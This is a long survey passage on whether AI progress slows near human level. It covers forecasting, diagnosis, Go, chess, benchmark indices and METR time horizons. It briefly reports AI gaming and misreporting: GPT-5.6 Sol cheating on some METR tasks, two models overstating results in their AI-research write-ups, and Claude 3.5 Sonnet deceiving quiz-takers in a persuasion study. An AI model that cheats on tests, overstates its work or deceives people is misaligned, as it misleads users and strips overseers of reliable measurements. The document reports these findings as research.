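Narayanan and Kapoor note that participants in tests of persuasion rarely have to give up much. In one study they discuss, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants only had to state whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Such tests do not show that AI can persuade anyone to do something dangerous.

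The results of *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the prediction. About 1,200 Americans took a quiz that paid for correct answers. While answering, some chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them towards a particular answer, right or wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who could earn a bonus for success. People chose the recommended answer about 68% of the time with the model and about 60% with human persuaders. The model's lead was larger, about ten percentage points, when it argued for a wrong answer, and those who believed it earned less.

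This counts against the second prediction, because people lost money by following the model. But they believed they were choosing the right answer, so the model deceived them about a fact rather than persuading them to harm themselves knowingly. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, whereas the prediction is about trained people. A professional negotiator or a practised fraudster might have matched the model. A fair test of persuasion would need skilled human persuaders and participants who knew what they stood to lose. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong reply to the essay, expects both predictions to fail.

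### Diagnosis

In diagnosis, AI has opened a wide lead over the doctors it was compared with. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap in log-odds |
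|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 2.2 |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.5 |

The physicians could use reference materials on the hard cases, unlike the doctors who averaged 20% in Microsoft's 2025 preprint. The system in that preprint scored between 80% and 85.5%, close to the 83% reported a year later. The two studies report on essentially the same approach and do not compare successive generations of models, so the similar scores are not evidence of a plateau.

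The choice of human baseline matters more here than in forecasting. A medical journal can publish a hard case with a confirmed diagnosis only if somebody worked out what the patient had, so the doctors who treated these patients, with specialists, laboratories and perhaps weeks of time, solved every case. MAI-DxO does far better than a generalist working alone, but the study doesn't show that it does better than the best medical teams. The study also leaves out cases nobody ever diagnosed, which would be the medical equivalent of open problems in mathematics.

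### Hurricane tracks

AI has improved weather forecasts a good deal, which it could not have done if human forecasters were already near the limit set by measurement errors. The news agency AFP reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which *Nature* published in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

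Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares an AI model's storm forecasts with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the centre did, by up to 30% five days ahead. It was about as good as the centre at predicting storms' strength. These results cover part of one season, and a few unusual storms could change them.

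The official forecasts come from experienced people who consult many computer models, including DeepMind's AI model, yet that model alone predicted storm tracks more accurately. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view that AI is not more capable than people who use AI, though in principle the forecasters could match the model by copying it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, and the same may be true of forecasting storm tracks.

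The comparison also shows that human forecasts are not necessarily near the limit of accuracy just because the outcome depends partly on chance. Hurricanes and elections are both partly unpredictable, but an AI model can learn about weather from decades of detailed records of an atmosphere that always obeys the same physical laws. National elections are rare, and voters and parties change between them, so there is much less to learn from. AI may have stopped near human level in political forecasting because people already use most of the available information.

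### How much room there is above people

As with Ng's X-rays, the lowest error rate anyone achieves shows how much of the others' error was avoidable. The physicians got 64% of the hard cases wrong and MAI-DxO got 17% wrong, so at least 47 of those 64 percentage points were avoidable. For hurricane tracks, up to 30% of the official five-day error was avoidable. Both figures may be too low, because a future system could do better.

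The same method shows almost no avoidable error in a good team's forecasts of world events. The best bots match the professionals, and apart from the 16 Senate races there is little sign that anyone can consistently beat a market price. This doesn't prove that forecasts can't improve. Repeated runs on FrontierMath also suggested that models were near their limit a year before GPT-6 Astra.

Mathematics has no irreducible error of this kind, except for statements that can be neither proved nor disproved from the accepted axioms. People could have proved the Riemann hypothesis but had not, and nobody knows how much else they could have proved.

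## Experiments on learning from human data and human judgement

Current AI systems depend on people for most things, although a computer can check a proof without human help. People wrote the text that language models learn to predict. They also grade many of the models' answers during later training and set the tests that developers use to decide whether a change improved a model.

Human level could therefore be special for these systems even if it is an arbitrary point for intelligence in general. A system can improve by learning what people know until it catches up with them. For it to improve further, someone or something has to produce better answers than people have given so far, which is likely to be harder. Ng's rule about labelled examples is a practical version of this argument.

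The argument would be weak if learners could easily do better than their teachers. Researchers have tested this in games and with invented facts.

### Go with and without human games

Go allows a direct comparison of learning with and without human examples. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the game without any. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

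The program starts with a neural network that plays at random. For each position, the network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. A search then runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The program plays against itself in this way, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the winner of the game. Each improvement in the network makes the next search stronger.

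*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared this network with a second one of the same design, trained to predict moves in human games. It tested both on games between professionals.

| Measure | Network trained on human games | Self-taught network after three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
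| Mean squared error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, yet the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Predicting a professional's moves includes predicting their mistakes, which does not help a player win. Prediction accuracy is also a poor guide to strength because good players often disagree about which move to play. A network built by Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) predicted 55% of expert moves, matching the accuracy of a 6 dan human player.

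AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professional Go players use, then shifted to variations that nobody had known. It learned about ladders, a way of capturing stones by chasing them across the board, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

Silver and colleagues suggest that expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". Their own results show that such a ceiling can be temporary. AlphaGo Master first learned from human games, then improved through self-play and won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero later beat it, but Master also used hand-designed features, so the defeat does not show that the human games had held it back.

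Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from search. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, but its network without search had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Search also lets a program teach itself. By spending more computing time on a move, the search finds a better one than the network could have chosen immediately, and the network then learns from that example.

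### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A system that only imitates its teachers can sometimes surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character of the record without being given the rules or shown a board.

Each model learned only from players rated up to a set limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, but the model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

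The gains appeared only at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model choose its most likely move almost every time. At the normal setting, a model plays each move about as often as the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, a perfect imitator of this kind cannot do better than the best of those players. At a low temperature, the model in effect plays the move that would win a vote among them.

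Suppose that in one position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. A model that copies these proportions also finds the best move 40% of the time. A model that always plays the most common move finds the best move every time, because no single mistake is as common. But suppose that in another position 50% of players make the same mistake and 40% find the best move. The model that plays the most common move always makes that mistake, so it does worse than the players it learned from.

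If players make scattered mistakes in nine positions out of ten and share a mistake in the tenth, this model finds the best move in 90% of positions, while each player finds it in 40%. More games by the same players would not raise the 90%, because the players share the remaining mistakes.

The chess results fit this explanation. A low temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions, as one would expect if the model was avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in stronger players' moves, and think the third model failed to improve because those players are more alike. But all three models ended up at about 1500, which may have been the most that such a small model could manage without seeing the board. Training the same model on players rated up to 2000 would help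 distinguish these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their work offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked at other ways a model can surpass its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each held some true and some false beliefs about it. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

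That result depends on the experts making random errors, but real people often share misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about those. With enough experts, the model could still become highly accurate, because most of its training text on a topic came from experts who knew about it.

They also studied questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where a composer was born and another might know which river runs through that town. A model that has learned to connect facts can then name the river that runs through the composer's birthplace, although neither expert could.

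In the experiments with random errors and with specialists, at least one expert usually knew the right answer, so the model was approaching the group's pooled knowledge. Imitation can therefore take a system well past a typical expert, and even past the best individual, but these experiments are weaker evidence that it can surpass a well-organised team. Connecting facts goes further, since the answer may be new to everyone.

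### When prediction requires more than the writer knew

Language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and human level is not a special point on this task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people play a game of predicting the next token in text from the web. The players guessed right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, then a leading model, guessed right 56% of the time. A model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 also beat every player.

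The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. People are not used to tokens, and the gap was considerably smaller when the researchers counted only whole words. The players also had little practice, although seven who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, did no better than the rest. In a second experiment, people were worse than GPT-2 at judging how likely one token was compared with another, but many may have struggled to express their judgement as a probability. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may outperform people partly because they store so much general knowledge, and that good predictors may still be poor at planning.

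Small models were therefore already better than people at predicting the next word when they were still much worse at writing. Developers did not need superhuman writers to achieve this, because the text itself shows which word comes next, whether or not anybody could have guessed it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the point further in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, another online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI trained on text up to 1601 that has to predict each position of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe wrote in his journal. Brahe never found the laws that govern the planets' motion, but discovering them would help the AI predict his entries more accurately, because the motion of Mars determined what he wrote. Human records contain information about the world that their writers did not understand, so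 a learner can get more from the records than the writers knew.

This shows what is possible in principle, but not that training will find the laws. A model can also predict well by memorising patterns that fail in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning lets a language model surpass human examples more directly. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program checks them, for example by running code against tests or verifying a proof. Training then makes the steps in the successful solutions more likely. People may still supply the problems and the checks, but they don't have to write solutions. If the model solves a problem once in 64 attempts, training can make it succeed often, and it may then be able to solve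 harder problems.

If every attempt fails, the training has nothing to reinforce. Researchers have therefore argued since 2025 about whether such training adds abilities or only sharpens those a model already has. The usual test gives the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and after training it solves A in 60% and never solves B. Its average success rate with one attempt has risen from 5.5% to 30%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only A.

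Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models did better when both had many attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia answered that longer training on more varied problems produced solutions that the original model did not find in any of its attempts.

The two results are compatible, since they come from different amounts and kinds of training. The distinction is also partly a matter of degree. A Go program that plays at random will eventually produce a brilliant game, but nobody would say that it already has the ability to play well. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so reinforcement learning can build an ability almost from nothing when practice is easy to generate and the winner is always known. The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026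 did not settle the dispute, because the models might have found the same proofs without reinforcement learning, given enough attempts.

Sharpening may be enough to take a model past human level. A superhuman solution that a model finds once in ten thousand attempts is of little use if nobody can recognise it, but with a reliable check, training can make the model find such solutions regularly. It is more doubtful whether the improvement carries over to tasks without a check.

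### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Tom Davidson, gives the most detailed account of what happens when human data runs out. Davidson considers a future in which AI systems take over AI software research, so that each improvement speeds up the next. He asks whether a shortage of data would stop this process, and distinguishes between the quantity of data, its quality and the range of skills it covers.

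Davidson worries least about the quantity of data, because better software can reach the same ability with less data and computing power. He sees quality as a bigger problem. He defines a human-quality ceiling as roughly the best training data that developers can easily get from human experts and from things people have made. Examples at this ceiling include an expert's step-by-step demonstration of how to design an experiment and a training exercise in which AI has to reproduce a complex piece of real software.

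Developers can improve their data below the ceiling by finding or buying better material. They filter out bad text, and have moved from ordinary crowd workers to credentialed specialists. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Above the ceiling, there is no better material to collect, so AI has to use computing power to make better examples than any it has seen.

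Davidson thinks this is possible, partly because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. AI can also think for longer to produce a better demonstration, much as AlphaGo Zero's search produced better moves. Genewein and colleagues also expect this to help, but note that simply training a model on its own output repeatedly can make it level off or get worse.

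Another method is to split a problem into parts, have the model answer each part, and train it on the combined answer. According to *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), this helps if the total error from answering the parts and combining them is smaller than the model's error when it answers directly. Suppose a model answers 80% of problems correctly in one step, and each problem has ten parts. If it gets each part right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the combined answer is right about 90% of the time, so the model can learn from it. At 97% per part, the combined answer is right only 74% of the time, and training on it would make the model worse.

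Davidson's other concern is what he calls a paradigm tax. Current AI systems learned about the transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs written by people. When AI invents an equally important technique, no such material will exist. AI could write up its discovery, but current systems learn poorly from a few documents. AI might therefore match human researchers on techniques that humans invented but fall below them on techniques it invented itself. Developers could address this by having AI write many varied examples, or by finding methods that learn from less data.

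Davidson predicts that passing the human-quality ceiling will cause a one-time slowdown. Suppose three successive steps of progress would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If making data from scratch adds 50% to each, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Progress is slower, but it still accelerates. He would be surprised if all the data problems together made the process take more than twice as long.

This depends on Davidson's assumption that the handicap is about the same at every step. If the steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long instead, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. That could happen if answers become harder to check as they get further beyond human ability. Davidson gives a reason to expect some extra difficulty at the ceiling, but much less reason to think the difficulty stays constant above it.

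He notes, however, that data in many areas has already been getting close to the human-quality ceiling. If AI software has kept improving at the same pace in those areas, which he finds plausible, the effect is probably small. Test results offer some support for this. On GPQA Diamond, for example, models improved almost as fast above the specialists' level as below it, although rising spending could have hidden a slowdown.

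### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a deeper obstacle they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn from words and symbols that already express human concepts. The models may be very good at combining these concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observation. If so, they would be superhuman only in speed and memory, and their rapid progress on tests would reflect mastery of what people already know.

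They illustrate this with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

The example supports nearly the opposite conclusion from the story about Brahe's journal, and nobody has run either experiment at full scale. There is far too little text from before Newton to train a modern model. No individual in 1650 could have worked out general relativity either, because it took many scientists, new instruments and more than two centuries. A fairer test would be whether a model could take the next step that a good scientist of the time took.

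AlphaGo Zero is a partial counterexample, since it found new patterns of play from board positions alone. But its developers gave it the rules and a perfect simulator, whereas a scientist has to work out what to measure. Recent results in mathematics are also mixed evidence, because many of the solved Erdős problems needed only small changes to known methods.

The barrier would limit single systems more than large groups of them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems might overcome it by learning through interaction with the world.

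### Judging answers that people could not have given

Even a system that can form new concepts needs a way to tell whether they are good. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. To keep improving general ability, developers need frequent, precise feedback that still works when the system is better than the people judging it. Without that feedback, progress could stall, or the system could get better at satisfying a faulty test. AI can help write tests and assist human judges, but this is useful only if somebody can tell when the AI is wrong.

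*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* estimates a system's accuracy using complementary labels, which state only that a particular answer is wrong. For example, a heart specialist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the system chose the ruled-out option on 10% of questions, it probably chose each of the other two wrong options about as often, so its accuracy is about 70%. Specialists can therefore measure a system's accuracy on questions that none of them can answer alone, provided the options they rule out are in fact wrong.

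*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a system learning only from human signals keeps some error no matter how large it becomes or how much data it gets.

The theorem compares two measures of a predictor *f*. One is its error against the true answers, *R*\*(*f*), and the other is its error against the answers that people give. Training can only reduce the second. If the predictors that agree best with people are not the ones that are closest to the truth, then as the number of examples *n* grows:

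$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\left[R^*(f_n) - R^*_{\text{best}}\right] \ge \gamma_H > 0$$

Here *R*\*<sub>best</sub> is the lowest true error any available predictor could reach, and *γ*<sub>H</sub> is the error that remains because human answers differ from true ones. Suppose the doctors who label the scans cannot tell two diseases apart and give both the same name. A system that learns only from their labels cannot tell the diseases apart either, however many scans it sees.

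The theorem is correct but assumes much of what it concludes, because its premise is that the best match to human answers differs from the truth. It also doesn't place the limit at human level. The chess models learned only from people and still surpassed them, because those people's scattered mistakes largely cancelled out. Rodriguez Dominguez counts random labelling errors among the causes of the lasting error, but they need not cause any if the right answer remains the most common one, and the errors that do last are those that people share.

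The experiments add little evidence. In one, a scoring model had to pick the correct solution from each pair of solutions to school mathematics problems. It was right 69.6% of the time when it used only human preferences, and 100% of the time when it also had a signal indicating which answer was correct. That signal came from the answer key, so a perfect score was bound to be possible. On real preference data, accuracy stayed below 47% with or without extra signals, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy from human labels alone was still rising or roughly level as the amount of data grew, so the results don't establish a lasting floor on error.

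According to the paper, the limit applies only while people are the sole source of information about the right answer. Running code, taking measurements or searching reliable records can supply information that the human labels leave out.

### Where dependence on people should slow progress most

Dependence on people should therefore matter least where a system can practise easily and a machine can check the result, as in Go, formal proofs and much of programming. It should matter more where results come slowly. A company may learn only after five years whether a strategy worked, and by then many other things will have changed.

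It should matter most where human judgement is the only check, for example on whether an explanation is clear or a research question is worth asking. First Proof's experts found that GPT-6 Astra's proofs were often correct but that its explanations in the same pieces of work were generally weak.

Even on such tasks, progress need not slow as soon as AI matches the best human performers, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce, as when a reader prefers a great novel they could not have written. But human judgements become less reliable as the differences become harder to see. If judges pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, about 100 independent comparisons are enough to be fairly confident which is better. If they are right only 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000, and more comparisons do not help if the judges share a bias. Progress on such a task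 would therefore slow gradually, as AI approaches the limit of what people can recognise as better.

Research on AI itself combines these conditions. Programs can test code and measure how well a new model predicts text, but Davidson notes that there is much less data showing good research taste than there is code. He also says that reinforcement learning still seems to generalise rather poorly. If that continues, developers may have to build separate training data for most parts of the research process, and progress could slow before or after AI matches human researchers.

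## Trends in overall capability and the abilities that lag

The evidence on pace has so far come from one kind of task at a time. Developers choose which tasks to work on, so fast progress on some could hide slow progress on others. Two measures are meant to cover many tasks at once. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines benchmark scores into a single index. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how long a task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes humans.

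### How Epoch's index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this method to AI. If some models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, which lets researchers compare models that never took the same test.

Each model *m* gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A program then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. In its basic form the model is:

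$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The log-odds of the expected score are *α*(*C* − *D*), so each extra point of capability adds the same amount of log-odds on any one benchmark. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model rated 150 should score 50%, one rated 160 should score 88%, and one rated 170 should score 98%. At 98% the benchmark is nearly saturated, and harder ones are needed to distinguish between models.

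Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

The table shows some of the models that held the record. The last value comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the others come from Epoch AI.

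| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The record rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since then, with no sign of slowing. The pace was about 15 points a year both from the first reasoning models to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, just behind the two leaders and one point below the trend line for that date.

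Pauses of several months are common and are weak evidence about the trend. No model beat GPT-4 for nearly a year, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points. In the summer of 2026 no new model beat Claude Fable 5, and by mid-August the record was two points below the trend line. GPT-6 Astra closed that gap in September.

### Whether progress sped up everywhere

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combined score on mathematics tests, and a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each and checked how well they predicted later results. For the first three, two straight lines described the data best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact growth rate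 is uncertain.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for those conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little data to detect a modest change.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such a check.

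The acceleration began a few months before models passed the specialists on GPQA Diamond. The introduction of reasoning models explains it much better than anything about human level does, but the timing is still evidence against the idea that progress slows as AI reaches expert level.

### Why the index has no human mark

The index has no agreed human score. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a rating, and hardly anyone has taken enough of them, since many require days of work or specialist knowledge.

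More data would not fully solve the problem, because the formula assumes that anyone who does well on the benchmarks that are harder for AI models also does well on the easier ones. People do not fit this pattern. Educated people from other fields do no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, but they could probably beat the best models at Epoch's flat-pack task. No single value of *C* reproduces both results, which is a practical example of the objection to a single scale of intelligence. When General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on a similar scale, it had to leave out the tests that people find easy.

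The index can therefore show whether overall AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, but not when AI surpasses people.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has human performance built into its unit. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success *p* to the human time *t*:

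$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \beta \ln\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)$$

Here *β* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

The people in the comparison work in software, machine learning or computer security, and have about five years of experience on average. They know as little about each task's background as a new employee would. Someone already familiar with a project might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so METR thinks its estimates probably overstate how long experts need.

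METR (2026) finds that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. At the faster pace, it grows almost sevenfold a year. METR sees no evidence of a slowdown, and warns against fitting an S-shaped curve to growth that has not yet slowed, because small differences in the data then produce very different estimates of the limit.

The two measures roughly agree. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so fourteen points a year would mean a doubling every 130 days. The match is partly luck, since METR's figure also covers 2023 and most of 2024, when the index rose more slowly. Both measures also depend heavily on programming.

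### Why long tasks are hard to measure

By May 2026, METR was running out of long tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

People have to be timed on each new task, which quickly becomes expensive as tasks get longer. Timing three people on each of twenty 16-hour tasks takes 960 hours of work. If each task instead takes a working month, or 160 hours, the total is 9,600 hours, which is about five years of one person's work and would cost nearly a million dollars at $100 an hour. Failed attempts would add to this. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows from 16 to 160 hours in about fourteen months.

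Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is more than four doublings above the lowest, or about twenty months of progress at the recent pace.

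Even with perfect data, no point on this scale marks human level. People have no fixed horizon, because someone given a year can do a task that takes a year. A system with a 16-hour horizon could be better than most professionals at one-hour tasks and much worse at month-long ones. The test tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can grade. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks and on tasks that people graded holistically.

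The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Whether abilities still rise together

A single index is most useful if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. Krakauer tested this on 39 models and 14 benchmarks, using the method psychologists use to look for general intelligence in people. The method finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. Such a combination usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people, but it accounted for 90% among the 19 models with complete results on five major tests.

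On four of those tests, the share changed over time:

| Models released | Number of models | Variation explained by the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise when reasoning models arrived, with some better at long searches for a solution and others better at recalling what they had learned. The sample is too small to confirm this, as he acknowledges. With only four models, the largest factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were pure noise.

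Saturation is another possible explanation. The four tests were MMLU, HumanEval and two sets of mathematics problems, and the best models of late 2024 were already close to the maximum score on several of them. When every model scores around 90%, the remaining differences depend partly on luck and errors in the answer key, so scores on different tests stop rising and falling together. This would weaken the common factor even if no model had specialised.

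Newer results show a little specialisation. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, compared with 166 overall. At 14 points a year, that six-point gap between the two subjects is about five months of progress. The gaps between what is easy for AI and what is easy for people are far larger.

### Abilities on which AI trails people

Completing whole freelance projects is one ability that lags. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. The gain is about 2.0 in log-odds, so progress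 has been fast from a very low start.

Epoch AI tested AI models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and the best models met 65% of the marking criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a later test none of six newer models met the standard for an employee either, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks. Benchmark makers often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the test.

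Robots are even further behind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, nearly all of which an ordinary adult can do.

Simulated robots have improved much faster. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) rated 44 robot control programs on one Elo scale, using almost 400,000 trials on four simulated benchmarks. The highest rating rose by about 70 points a year until June 2026 and has risen by about 730 a year (4.2 in log-odds) since then. The faster rate is based on only about five months of data. Simulations also leave out much of what makes a real kitchen difficult.

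General language models now compete with the specialised programs. On RoboDojo, the hardest of the four benchmarks, the best specialised program scores 42%, while Anthropic reports 65% for Claude Fable 5.2, which had no robot training. Yang and colleagues found that language models did relatively well on open-ended tasks and relatively badly on tasks that need precision or many steps. The simulated tasks include pouring balls into a vase and organising a table, so progress sped up while robots were still below the level of a typical adult. Evidently, the pace of progress can change before systems reach human level.

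AI also needs far more examples than people do. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, while developers train language models on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Deployed models have trouble learning a series of new things without forgetting old ones. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a test in which AI plays a complex board game repeatedly, and the first results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience.

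AI performance at a game can still improve quickly as developers produce new models. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. But this compares successive models, whereas a person improves by playing. If the lag in learning persists, AI could keep surpassing people at one task after another and still be slower than a person to learn a new one.

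The leading AI systems of 2025 did far worse than people on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a new rule. People solved the puzzles in 62% of 13,405 attempts, taking a median of 2.2 minutes. This comparison predates the models at the top of Epoch's index, so it does not show that the gap still exists.

### AI research as a point of feedback

AI systems' ability to do AI research could change the pace of progress on everything else. A system that could do the work of AI researchers could help build its successor, which could then do the work faster. By contrast, a chess program that surpasses the world champion does not make the next chess program easier to write.

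Human level could be a threshold for this work because people limit the speed of research as long as they do part of it. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90%, and 100 when it does 99%. Most of the speed-up comes when AI takes over the last few parts.

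The threshold that matters here is matching human researchers on every essential part of their job. An AI system that is superhuman at writing code but poor at choosing experiments still has to wait for people. Because AI abilities are uneven, AI reaches this threshold later than its average ability suggests, but the change in pace could be sharper when it does.

Two tests from 2026 suggest that AI had not reached that level. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence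 of whether they could have invented it.

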